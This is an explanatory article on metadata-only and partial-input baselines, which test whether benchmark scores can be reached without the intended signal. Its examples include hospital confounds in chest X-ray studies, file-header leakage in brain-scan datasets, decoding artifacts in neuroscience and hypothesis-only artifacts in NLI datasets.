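# Metadata-only baselines: how benchmarks can be solved without the signal they are meant to test

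## What a benchmark score is meant to show, and how incidental information can produce it

A metadata-only baseline is a classifier that is given only incidental facts about the items in a benchmark, such as which hospital produced a scan or the size of an image file, and not the scan or image itself. Researchers use it as a control. If it scores well, a high score on the benchmark is not enough to show that a model has learned the task the benchmark is meant to test. This problem occurs in medical imaging, language, neuroscience and the evaluation of AI agents.

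*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four components of a benchmark: a learning problem, which specifies what a model must predict; a data set with a standard division into training and test items; a metric; and a public leaderboard. Each item pairs an input with a label, the answer that the benchmark's makers treat as correct. An input might be a chest X-ray and its label "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Researchers train a model on the labelled training items and then score it on the test items, which were not used in training. This catches a model that has only memorised its training items.

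The signal of interest is the part of the input that the benchmark is meant to test, such as the anatomy in a scan or the brain activity in a recording. Metadata are incidental facts about an item, such as its source, its date, its file format, its place in the recording order, or the person it came from. Whether a fact counts as metadata depends on the benchmark's purpose. A patient's age is metadata if the benchmark tests whether a model can see pneumonia in a lung, but it is ordinary evidence if the benchmark tests whether the model can diagnose from everything a doctor would know.

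### The usual scores

Accuracy is the share of test items that a model labels correctly. On its own it means little, because a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the most common label still gets some items right. That classifier's score is the majority baseline. *Beyond Synthetic Augmentation* (2025) gives the standard example: if 95% of the items are negative, always answering "negative" yields 95% accuracy but finds no positive cases. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by averaging the accuracies for each class, so always answering "negative" scores 100% on the negatives, 0% on the positives and 50% overall.

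Many classifiers output a number, such as an estimated probability of illness, and leave the cut-off to the user. For these, researchers often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive item gets a higher number than a randomly chosen negative one, with a tie counting as half. Perfect ordering gives 1, and a classifier that assigns every item the same number gets 0.5. A constant answer therefore scores no better than chance on balanced accuracy or AUROC, but correct answers count in full on both measures even when they come from metadata.

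### From a score to an ability

Statistics alone can justify one inference from a test score. If the test items are independent of the model, drawn at random from some population and numerous enough, the error rate on them approximates the error rate on further items from that population. Freiesleben and Zezulka call this the generalization inference. People who quote benchmark scores usually want to claim more, such as that the model can recognise objects or detect pneumonia. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe two further steps needed to support such claims. Extrapolation goes from one benchmark to other benchmarks for the same task, and requires that performance hold up across related data and metrics. Conceptualization goes from benchmarks to the task itself, and requires that the learning problem describe the task, the data represent its classes and the metric reflect success at it.

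Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a score is evidence about what the test claims to measure. They have long had to defend tests of things that nobody can observe directly. Construct validity receives less attention in machine learning. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that 53.4% presented evidence of it.

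The best-known example of a test score without the underlying ability is a horse named Hans. Early in the twentieth century, he drew crowds in Germany by tapping out the answers to sums with his hoof, and an official commission found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer, as he reports in *Clever Hans*. Across the various series of trials, Hans got 90 to 100% of the questions right when the questioner knew the answer and at most 10% when the questioner did not. In trials with large blinders, he answered 89% correctly if he could see the questioner and 2 out of 35 if he could not. Questioners were unintentionally jerking their heads slightly upward when the tapping reached the right number, and Hans stopped when he saw the movement. Testing him on more new sums would not have revealed this as long as the questioner knew the answers and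 stood in view.

Machine learning researchers usually call this shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a toy experiment that trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere in the frame, because it had learned their positions rather than their appearance.

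At least three rules solve the original problem. A classifier can go by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Testing on more pictures of the same kind cannot show which rule the network uses, because the same process produced the training and test pictures and location predicts category in both. A high test score therefore supports the inference that the network will keep scoring well on such pictures, but not that it can recognise stars. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to harder conditions.

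A shortcut exploits a spurious correlation, one that comes from how people made the data and may not hold elsewhere. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) traces these correlations mostly to selection: data sets too small to rule out a simple wrong hypothesis, over-represented groups, or sampling noise. Some correlations with metadata are not spurious. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2020) points out that older adults have a higher risk of pneumonia in general, so a model that learns this may do better at other hospitals too.

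*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a more exact definition, but one that excludes cases that matter here. The definition splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part must carry information about the target that the core part lacks, and in deployment it must carry none. Location in the stars-and-moons pictures does not meet this definition, because shape already determines the category and so location adds nothing. The network still relied on location. A redundant shortcut can still do harm if it is easier to learn than the signal of interest, so the looser definition is more useful for judging benchmarks.

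### Baselines that lack the signal

Geirhos and colleagues recommend checking whether some baseline does surprisingly well even though it lacks the intended features, such as a model that answers questions about a film without receiving the film. These baselines differ in the information they use. A constant-answer baseline, usually the majority baseline, uses no information about the individual item. A partial-input baseline gets part of the real input, but too little to do the task as intended. A blind baseline, for example, gets a question without its picture. A metadata-only baseline gets facts about the item but none of the signal.

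*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used collection of fake and genuine news, presents its metadata-only test as a direct analogue of the partial-input tests that researchers had earlier run on language benchmarks. Both kinds of test are easy to run, and success in either is a reason to examine the benchmark closely. But a good result means something different in each. A full-input model gets everything the benchmark supplies, which includes whatever a partial-input baseline uses but may not include the facts that a metadata-only baseline uses. For example, an image classifier isn't given the hospital's name, so it also matters whether the name can be inferred from the image.

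### How much metadata alone can score

Suppose a benchmark asks whether a scan shows a certain illness, and its 1,000 scans come from two hospitals.

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Hospital B | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Both | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |

Answering "healthy" every time gets 550 scans right, so the majority baseline is 55%. A classifier given only the name of the hospital can do no better than to choose the more common label at each one, "ill" for A and "healthy" for B. That gets 400 + 450 = 850 scans right, or 85%.

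The general formula for the best accuracy obtainable from metadata M is:

best accuracy from M = Σₘ p(m) × max over y of p(y | m)

Here m ranges over the values of M, p(m) is the probability that an item has the value m, and p(y | m) is the probability of label y among items with that value. A rule that uses only m must give the same answer, or the same mixture of answers, to every item with that m, so its most accurate choice is the most likely label. The formula averages the resulting success rates, weighted by p(m). For the two hospitals, this gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.85. The probabilities describe the population the items come from, and counts from a small sample can be badly misleading. If every file in a sample had a different size, a table of sizes and labels would predict the labels of those files with 100% accuracy but be useless for new ones.

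Predicting from the hospital's name reduces the majority baseline's 450 errors by 300, or two thirds. Statisticians call this proportion Goodman and Kruskal's lambda.

The hospital rule also scores well on balanced accuracy and AUROC. It correctly labels 400 of the 450 ill patients (0.889) and 450 of the 550 healthy ones (0.818), which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.854. AUROC is computed over the 450 × 550 = 247,500 pairs of one ill and one healthy patient. If the classifier ranks everyone from A above everyone from B, it orders 180,000 pairs correctly and 5,000 wrongly, and it ties the 62,500 pairs in which both patients come from the same hospital. Counting each tie as half gives 211,250 out of 247,500, or 0.854 again. The two figures always agree when the metadata take only two values and the classifier gives each value its own label.

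These scores depend on the proportion of ill patients at each hospital. If each hospital had contributed 225 ill and 275 healthy patients (45% ill), "healthy" would be the better guess at both. Accuracy from the hospital alone would fall to 55%, and balanced accuracy and AUROC would fall to 0.5. This could happen even if the illness looked exactly the same on the scans in both versions of the benchmark.

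Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) describe a case of this with real chest X-rays in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They pooled images from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% carried a pneumonia label, with images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, where 1.2% did. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. Accuracy would not have shown this link, because "no pneumonia" is the more common label at both hospitals and the formula above therefore returns the majority baseline. A metadata-only baseline that reports only accuracy can therefore miss a strong link between metadata and label.

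Their neural network, which saw the images, scored 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH when the same images were tested one hospital at a time. The pooled score is probably higher because, by the published counts, about 73% of all the possible pairs in the pooled data match a pneumonia patient from Mount Sinai with a pneumonia-free patient from NIH. Knowing the hospital is enough to put such a pair in the right order, but it doesn't help when both patients come from the same hospital.

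### From metadata to a model's answers

Metadata can account for a model's score only if the metadata predict the label, the signal reveals the metadata, and the model uses that information. The 0.861 result shows that the hospital predicts the label in the pooled X-rays.

An image can reveal its own metadata. Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify the hospital from a chest X-ray, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the test images from both Mount Sinai and NIH. The metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient helped, but most regions of an image were enough on their own. Jabbour and colleagues predicted a patient's sex from a chest X-ray with an AUROC of 0.96. Ordinary photographs also carry such traces. Vision models are sensitive to camera settings and image compression, and *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) links this sensitivity to correlations between those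 settings and the subjects of the training photographs.

A model may not use incidental information even when it can detect it. To test whether theirs did, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had 5% pneumonia overall, and only the division of cases between the hospitals changed. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the network's AUROC on test images from those hospitals was 0.739. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it rose to 0.899, although pneumonia was no easier to see. On images from a third source, in Indiana, the same change lowered AUROC from 0.732 to 0.641. The Indiana set contained only 39 pneumonia cases, so the size of that fall is uncertain. The rise on images from the original two hospitals is firmer evidence that the network was using the hospital to predict pneumonia.

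A metadata-only baseline measures only how well the metadata predict the label. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) used file headers alone to separate brain scans with tumours from scans without them, at 0.959 balanced accuracy. The image networks they tested never receive those headers, so this result does not show that the networks took a shortcut. Showing that requires other tests, such as changing the evidence and seeing whether the answers change. But the link between metadata and label is enough to make a score ambiguous. If the hospital alone predicts the label with 85% accuracy, a full-input model that also scores 85% may have learned to recognise the illness or to tell the hospitals apart.

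## How to build and score a metadata-only baseline

To build a metadata-only baseline, researchers replace each item's signal with a row of incidental facts about the item, train a classifier on those rows and score it like any other model. This takes little computing. Vangala and colleagues say theirs takes minutes to run without a graphics processor. But some choices in this process can make the score far too low or too high.

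### The procedure

1. List every field tied to the making of the data. For brain scans, Vangala and colleagues used each file's pixel dimensions, aspect ratio, size, bytes per pixel, image mode and JPEG quantization tables, which set how coarsely the software compressed the picture. For a laboratory experiment, the list would include the order of the trials, the recording session and the person. The baseline cannot detect a link through a field that nobody listed, so the list belongs in the published result, as Shao (2026), in *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence*, recommends.

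2. Check that no field carries the signal of interest. Average brightness is doubtful, for example, because it comes from the scan itself. Vangala and colleagues therefore ran their baseline with and without brightness summaries. Adding them raised balanced accuracy only from 0.959 to 0.966 for tumour against no tumour, but from 0.652 to 0.830 for a four-way task that also separates three types of tumour. Even file size is not perfectly clean, because detailed pictures compress less well. A field must not contain the item's own label either. A hospital's illness rate is acceptable only if it comes from the training items.

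3. Choose a classifier that can find interactions between fields. Vangala and colleagues used gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each one correcting errors left by those before it.

4. Fit the classifier on the official training split, and score it on the official test split with the benchmark's own metric. Cross-validation, which divides the items into parts called folds and predicts each fold with a model trained on the others, can give a very different answer. On a collection of children's chest X-rays, the file features of Vangala and colleagues scored 0.992 by cross-validation within the training split, but 0.496 on the official test split. The link between file and label was strong in the training images but did not carry over to the test images, so it could not have raised a model's official score. If a benchmark has no training split, researchers can cross-validate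 on the test items.

5. Compare the result with the majority baseline, with scores from shuffled labels and with the full-input model. On the brain scans, the nine image networks scored between 0.830 and 0.989 at telling tumour from no tumour. The file-header baseline, at 0.959, beat the weakest of them and came within 0.01 of two others.

6. Report an interval that respects groups, such as several scans from one patient. A simple method is to draw patients at random with replacement, keep all the scans of each patient drawn, recompute the score and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the recomputed scores form the interval.

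Groups matter because a model tends to get related items right or wrong together. One source of the brain scans contains 3,064 images from only 233 patients, about 13 each. If errors on two images from the same patient had a correlation of 0.5, and every patient contributed equally, the variance of the score would be 1 + 12 × 0.5 = 7 times what it would be for independent images. The score would then be only about as precise as one from 440 independent images, and an interval that ignored the patients would be less than half as wide as it should be. The records needed to group items are often missing. Vangala and colleagues could trace only 201 of the benchmark's 1,600 test images to a patient. The ranges they report beside their networks' scores come from training each network three times, so they reflect the randomness of training but not how much the scores would change with a new set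 of patients.

When several questions concern the same scene, randomly dividing items into folds can put some of those questions in training and others in the test fold. A classifier may then benefit from having trained on questions about that scene. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which tested visual benchmarks with classifiers given no images, therefore reports results for both random folds and folds grouped by scene or image.

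### Why a weak classifier understates the problem

A low baseline score can mean that the metadata hold little information about the label, or that the classifier could not extract it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make this distinction exact. They measure information relative to a family of models V, such as all logistic regressions. Each model gives a probability to every possible label, and its loss on an item is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct one. Certainty in the right answer costs 0 bits and a probability of one half costs 1 bit. Usable information is the drop in loss that the family gains from the input:

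I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss any model in V can reach without the input X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest any model in V can reach with X. In the two-hospital example from the previous section, 45% of the patients were ill overall, 80% at one hospital and 10% at the other. The best constant prediction has an average loss of 0.993 bits. Predicting each hospital's own rate lowers the loss to 0.595 bits, so the hospital's name carries about 0.40 bits of usable information.

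Suppose the files omit the hospital's name, but one hospital numbers its scans with even numbers and the other with odd numbers. The file number determines the hospital, so in the classical sense it carries the same 0.40 bits. A logistic regression on the raw number would gain almost nothing, because its prediction can only rise or fall steadily as the number grows. Adding an "odd or even" field would make all 0.40 bits usable. Xu and colleagues make the same point with encrypted messages. Encryption leaves the classical information unchanged, but no realistic model can use it until the messages are decrypted. The encoding of the fields therefore matters as much as the choice of classifier in a metadata-only baseline.

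A baseline can also miss information that depends on a combination of fields. Suppose two hospitals each use an old and a new scanner, with equal numbers of scans from all four combinations. Every scan from hospital A's old scanner or hospital B's new one shows an ill patient, and all the others show healthy patients. Neither the hospital nor the scanner predicts illness alone. A logistic regression that adds a contribution from each field gives every patient a 50% chance of illness, so it extracts zero bits of usable information. A decision tree that splits by hospital and then by scanner classifies every scan correctly, which gives one full bit. Even a tree can miss a pattern this balanced if the fitting algorithm stops when no single split helps, so it's worth trying more than one classifier.

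Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, describe a way to detect such dependence. They shuffle each field's values separately within each class, which preserves each field's link to the label but destroys the combinations. In the scanner example, accuracy would fall from 100% to 50%.

The score of any one classifier is only a lower bound on what the metadata could yield, as Brown and colleagues point out about their own test. Adding models to a family can never raise the lowest loss it can reach, because all the old models remain available. But researchers have to find the best model from limited data, and Xu and colleagues warn that a family can be too simple to express the link between the metadata and the labels, or so complex that it overfits. The practical solution is to compare several classifiers by cross-validation within the training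 split and evaluate only the best one on the test split.

Shao gives a real case of a weak model producing a false negative, in a different kind of test. The data came from SNLI, a language benchmark in which a model must decide whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Swapping the premises between items made almost no difference to a logistic regression on word counts, which suggested that the labels did not depend on the premises. But the same swap lowered the accuracy of BERT, a language model, by 37 percentage points.

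*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) estimates usable information by training one model with the input and another with an empty input, then subtracting the first model's average loss on held-out items from the second's. On SNLI, the full input gave BERT between 1.06 and 1.31 bits of usable information per item, depending on the class. The hypothesis alone gave 0.55 to 0.59 bits, and the premise alone gave almost none. About half of the usable information was therefore available without the premise, which the task is meant to require. The estimate is sensitive to overfitting. After ten passes through the training data, the models' accuracy was only slightly below its peak, but the estimated information was at its lowest, because the probabilities the models assigned to the correct labels fell before their predictions became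 wrong.

A conditional version comes closer to what a benchmark's users want to know, which is how much the signal adds once a model already has the metadata M:

I_V(X → Y | M) = H_V(Y | M) − H_V(Y | M, X)

To estimate how much usable information the signal adds to the metadata, researchers compare a model that gets only the metadata with one that gets both. *Data Checklist* (2024) includes this measure in its unit tests for data sets, which are built from usable information. Subtracting the information in the metadata from the information in the signal would not give the same answer, because the two can overlap. The value can be near zero even when the signal is informative. If the hospital completely determined the label, for example, even a perfectly legible scan would add nothing.

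### Testing against shuffled labels

With few test items, a baseline can beat the majority score by luck. A permutation test measures how easily that happens. Researchers shuffle the labels, so that any remaining link to the metadata is accidental, then train and score the classifier again, and repeat this many times. If w is the number of shuffles and b the number that score at least as high as the real labels, then

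p = (b + 1) / (w + 1)

The added ones count the real labelling as one of the possible arrangements. If none of 999 shuffles reaches the real score, p is 0.001. Many software packages report b / w instead, which would be zero here. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) argues that a test using only some of the possible arrangements shouldn't give zero, because a test using all of them never could. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the assumptions under which the formula with the added ones is exact.

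The shuffle also has to keep groups intact. If each patient has ten recordings and one diagnosis, shuffling labels recording by recording would make the same patient ill in some recordings and healthy in others. This breaks the consistency of labels within each patient as well as the link under test, and it can make an ordinary score look extraordinary. In *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017) instead give each person one shuffled diagnosis for all their recordings.

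Scores from labels shuffled in this way do not always centre on chance. Suppose eight people each have two recordings, one in the training set and one in the test set. A classifier that can recognise each person can learn their shuffled diagnosis from the training set and repeat it on the test set. It can score close to 100% even though the shuffled diagnoses are meaningless. Chaibub Neto and colleagues therefore use the median shuffled score to measure how much a classifier gains from recognising people. If all of each person's recordings are on the same side of the split, this advantage disappears and the shuffled scores centre on chance.

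This affects how to interpret a metadata-only baseline that includes a person's identifier, or fields that reveal it. If the baseline has an AUROC of 0.90 and the median AUROC with shuffled labels is 0.88, almost all of its apparent success comes from having the same people in the training and test data. Comparing the baseline with chance, an AUROC of 0.5, would have suggested a strong link between metadata and disease.

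### The chance-corrected share

The chance-corrected share puts the baseline and the full-input model on a common scale:

share = (baseline − chance) / (full-input − chance)

Chance is the majority baseline for accuracy, 0.5 for AUROC, and one divided by the number of classes for balanced accuracy. A share of 0 means the metadata-only model scores no better than chance, and a share of 1 means it scores as well as a model given the full input.

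For detecting tumours in the brain scans, the share is (0.959 − 0.5) / (0.989 − 0.5), or 94%, measured against the best network. For the four-way task it is (0.652 − 0.25) / (0.950 − 0.25), or 57%. File headers are therefore much better at separating tumours from healthy brains than at separating all four classes. In the pooled chest X-rays from the previous section, where the hospital alone had an AUROC of 0.861 and the network 0.931, the share is 84%. These shares do not measure what proportion of the network's correct answers came from metadata.

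Dividing the baseline's score by the full-input score without subtracting chance can mislead. Suppose 90% of the items have the same label, the metadata yield 91% accuracy and the full-input model reaches 95%. The plain ratio is 96%, but the metadata account for only one of the five points above the 90% chance level, a share of 20%. Shao found a plain ratio of 64.3% but a chance-corrected share of 3% in an artificial test set modelled on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark.

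The share becomes unstable when the full-input model is close to chance, because the denominator is close to zero. Shao also built a test set of 600 questions from the real HotpotQA, in which 578 have the same label, so a model can beat the majority baseline by at most 22 questions. A classifier that saw only the questions got 585 right (97.5%), 7 more than the majority baseline. A difference of a few answers in the full-input model's score could then change whether the benchmark looks partly or wholly solvable without its evidence. If that model got 588 right, the share would be 70%. At 586 it would be 88%, at 583 it would be 140%, and at 578 it would be undefined.

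A share above 100% can also come from a weak full-input model. Against the weakest brain-scan network, which scored 0.830, the file-header baseline has a share of 139%. The best available full-input model is a fairer comparison. The three scores should appear beside the share so readers can see how it arose. To get an interval for the share, researchers can resample patients as in step 6 and recompute the baseline and full-input scores on the same patients each time. If the full-input model's lead over chance could plausibly be zero, it's better to report only the scores.

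### The Same Analysis Approach

A control can use the right fields and still fail if its analysis differs from the main one. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2018) shows this with an example from brain decoding. Decoding means training a classifier to predict from brain activity which of several things a person was seeing or doing (Grootswagers, Wardle and Carlson, 2016, *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses*). With two equally common conditions, guessing gets 50% right, so a higher score is evidence that the recordings contain information about the condition.

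In the example, a researcher wants to know whether brain activity differs between conditions A and B. There are four runs, or recording sessions, each with one trial of A and one of B. The researcher worries that people respond differently to whatever comes second, so they counterbalance the order by putting A first in two runs and B first in the other two. Suppose the condition has no effect, and brain activity measures 10 in every first trial and 20 in every second trial.

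| | Run 1 (A first) | Run 2 (A first) | Run 3 (B first) | Run 4 (B first) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition A | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| Condition B | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 15 |

A t-test, which compares the two means, correctly finds no difference. The researcher then tries leave-one-run-out classification, which trains a classifier on three runs and tests it on the fourth, holding out each run in turn. With no real effect, the expected score is 50%, but the classifier scores 0%.

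For example, with run 1 held out, A averages 16.7 in the three training runs (10, 20 and 20) and B averages 13.3 (20, 10 and 10), so the classifier learns that high values mean A. But in run 1, A measured 10 and B measured 20, so the classifier gets both wrong. The same happens with each of the other runs. Because the four runs are balanced, removing one leaves two runs with the opposite order and only one with the same order, so the classifier always learns the wrong order for the held-out run.

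A conventional control would not detect this. Suppose reaction times follow the same pattern, with 100 milliseconds on every first trial and 200 on every second trial. A t-test on the reaction times would find no difference between A and B, so the researcher might conclude that trial order is not the explanation. The control fails because it compares means over all four runs, whereas the main analysis trains on three.

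Görgen and colleagues propose putting other data through exactly the same analysis as the brain recordings, in three kinds of test:

- Variables of the experimental design. With the condition itself as input, coded as 1 and 2, the classifier should score 100%, and it does. With the run number it scores 50%, because both trials in a run have the same number and get the same answer. With the trial's position it scores 0%, which exposes the problem.
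- Other measurements from the same experiment. The reaction times that passed the t-test now score 0%, which shows that trial order affected the participants as well as being a flaw on paper.
- Random data containing no effect. Here the scores should average 50%, and they do. This test checks the analysis for biases that don't depend on any particular variable.

A metadata-only baseline resembles the tests on design variables, which researchers can run before collecting any data because they need no recordings. Grootswagers and colleagues use a related check that does need recordings. They include the 100 milliseconds before each picture appears, when the brain cannot yet contain information about it. If a classifier scores above chance in that period, it is using information from something other than the picture.

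The same tests can also show whether a repair works. One option is to choose the order at random for each run. The average score over many such experiments is 50%, but three in eight experiments score 0%, half score 75% and one in eight scores 100%. A better repair is to train on one run with A first and one with B first, and test on the other two. Trial order is then balanced in every training set, and every experiment scores 50%. Görgen and colleagues also found, in brain scans of 17 people, that leaving out one run at a time produced scores significantly below chance, and that balancing the order within every training set removed the bias.

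Their other example is a subtler fault, which they found using random data. Participants pressed a button with the left hand 12 times per run and with the right hand 3 times. The analysis averaged the presses for each hand, so the classifier received equal numbers of left and right examples. Yet it appeared to detect the hand across large parts of the brain within two seconds of the press, before the blood-flow signal could have responded. When they ran the analysis on 10,000 sets of random numbers, 33% produced a significant effect instead of the intended 5%. An average of 12 values varies less than an average of 3, and even a linear classifier can exploit that difference. With equal numbers of presses, the rate fell to 5.4%.

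Holding out one item at a time, a common practice with small data sets, can also make a metadata-only baseline appear to be at chance when the metadata do predict the label. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) study this problem in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*. If 5 of 10 patients are ill, holding out an ill one leaves 4 ill patients among 9, and holding out a healthy one leaves 5 among 9. The held-out patient's class is therefore always slightly underrepresented in the training set. On purely random data, logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.23 instead of 0.5. They correct this by dropping one random training item with the opposite label to the held-out one, so that the class proportions stay the same each time. On 49 public data sets, this raised the median AUROC of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81.

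The control should therefore use the same split, averaging, metric and statistical test as the main analysis, with only the input replaced. It should use both the main analysis's classifier and a more flexible one that can find interactions. If the main result comes from a linear classifier, running that classifier on the metadata shows what it would score if the recordings contained only those fields in that form. A more flexible classifier shows how much the fields reveal about the label in any form, which matters because the signal may encode them differently. For example, the hospital may be obvious from a scan even if the metadata identifies it only by whether the file number is odd or even. Running both takes little extra effort, and a low score from the linear classifier alone doesn't show that the benchmark can't be solved from metadata.

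## Labels that show in how annotators wrote the text

In many language benchmarks, the incidental information is in the text itself, rather than outside the signal like a hospital's name or a file header. Annotators wrote each sentence to fit a requested label, and people write differently for different labels.

The best-studied example is natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise implies a hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). SNLI, a dataset for this task, contains about 550,000 sentence pairs.

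### How a requested label shapes a sentence

To create SNLI, online workers read the caption of a photograph and wrote three new sentences, one for each label. In a typical example from *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018), the caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks who is talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis is that at least three people are on the dock. The neutral one is that she sells the sticks to help provide for her family, and the contradiction is that she is not taking money for them.

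Annotators can use shortcuts to write a sentence with a given label. A vaguer version of the caption is almost certain to be entailed. An invented purpose is plausible, but the caption can't confirm it, so the sentence is neutral. Adding "not" usually produces a contradiction. The SNLI instructions may have suggested some of these shortcuts. Their example was a caption about two dogs running through a field, with hypotheses about animals outdoors (entailment), puppies running to catch a stick (neutral), and pets sitting on a couch (contradiction). "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in SNLI.

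A simple way to measure such an association is the share of a word's occurrences that fall under one label:

p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, calculated how often particular words occur with each label in 133,629 SNLI training pairs. "Sleeping" occurs 1,747 times, 84% of them in contradictions, presumably because a sleeping person can't be doing whatever the caption describes. "Nobody" occurs in contradictions 93% of the time. "Tall" occurs in neutral sentences 85% of the time, and "least", as in "at least", occurs in entailments 92% of the time.

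Length also helps predict the label. The median neutral hypothesis has 9 words, while 60% of the entailed ones have 7 or fewer. Gururangan and colleagues call all these regularities annotation artifacts. They point out that even the most predictive words are rare, so a classifier has to combine many small clues.

### Scores without the premise

To measure how well the clues predict the labels, Gururangan and colleagues trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone. They used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and two-word phrases. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, against a majority baseline of 34.3%. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a later benchmark that adds fiction, letters and telephone speech, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, against baselines of about 35%. The best full-input model they tested scored 86.5% on SNLI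 and 77.0% on the first MultiNLI set. The fastText classifier's gain over the majority baseline was therefore 63% of the full-input model's gain on SNLI and 44% on the first MultiNLI set.

In the same year, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten benchmarks with a neural network that encodes only the hypothesis. It beat the majority baseline on six of them:

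| Benchmark | How the hypotheses arose | Majority baseline | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote one per label | 34.3% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI (development set) | Workers wrote one per label | 35.5% | 55.5% |
| SPR | Templates filled from existing annotations | 65.4% | 86.6% |
| SciTail | Science questions and answers turned into statements | 60.0% | 66.6% |
| JOCI | Software generated them and workers judged them | 57.3% | 62.6% |
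| FN+ | Software replaced words in existing sentences | 57.5% | 61.1% |

On the other four, the network did no better than the majority baseline. It beat the baseline by a large margin on the two benchmarks whose sentences people wrote for the task, but two cases are too few to show whether this method is the worst, and Poliak and colleagues found no clear pattern across methods.

The reasons for success also differ between datasets. In FN+, replacing a word often broke the grammar, and broken grammar was a sign of "not entailed". In samples of 50, 88% of the sentences that the network correctly labelled entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly labelled not entailed. In SPR, the hypotheses include statements such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", which anyone who knows the words can judge without a premise. Judging them takes real knowledge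 about the world, but not inference from one sentence to another.

One of the four low scores, the one on DPR, is also misleading. Each DPR hypothesis repeats the whole premise and replaces a pronoun with one of the two things it might refer to, so the hypothesis alone contains nearly everything needed for the task. The network still scored 49.95%, but the best published full-input model scored only 49.5%. Neither model could do the task, so the low baseline is weak evidence that DPR is free of artifacts.

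### Why the logic of the control is the same

Hypothesis-only baselines use part of the real input, so they are partial-input baselines rather than metadata-only ones, but the same reasoning applies. The task is to judge how two sentences are related, which a classifier can't do if it is given only one of them. Anything it scores above the majority baseline must come from something other than that judgment.

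In SNLI, that source is the request the worker was answering, which is close to being metadata. The request specifies the label, and the worker's wording partly reveals the request. Every full-input model also receives that wording.

### The hard subset

Gururangan and colleagues then split each test set into an "easy" subset, which fastText had labelled correctly without the premise, and a "hard" subset, which it had not. They trained three of the strongest inference models of the time on the original training data. On SNLI, the best model reached 93.4% accuracy on the easy subset and 72.7% on the hard one, where the other two scored 69.4% and 71.3%. On the first MultiNLI test set, the best model scored 87.6% on easy items and 64.1% on hard ones.

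"Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data" concluded that the models relied heavily on artifacts. Their drop in accuracy on the hard subset fits that explanation, but it doesn't measure how much they relied on artifacts. The hard subset contains only items that fastText got wrong, so a model that had learned only fastText's rule would score zero on it. But the subset probably also has more ambiguous and mislabelled items, because their wording is less likely to match the official label, and any model would do worse on those. Showing that a model ignores the premise requires a different experiment.

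A benchmark's makers also can't solve the problem by simply deleting the easy items. If they removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would become a clue to the neutral and entailment labels instead. Gururangan and colleagues attribute the problem to the distribution of items, not to errors in individual items.

### What changed after 2018

The models in these experiments are long obsolete, but the experiments changed how researchers present new benchmarks. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro, 2020) surveyed papers that introduced data sets for inference and reading comprehension. Three from 2018 and seven from 2019 reported partial-input baselines or a search for give-away cues. Some data set creators also began to discard items that a trained model answered too easily. But nobody had yet published any such check for 36 of the 75 data sets.

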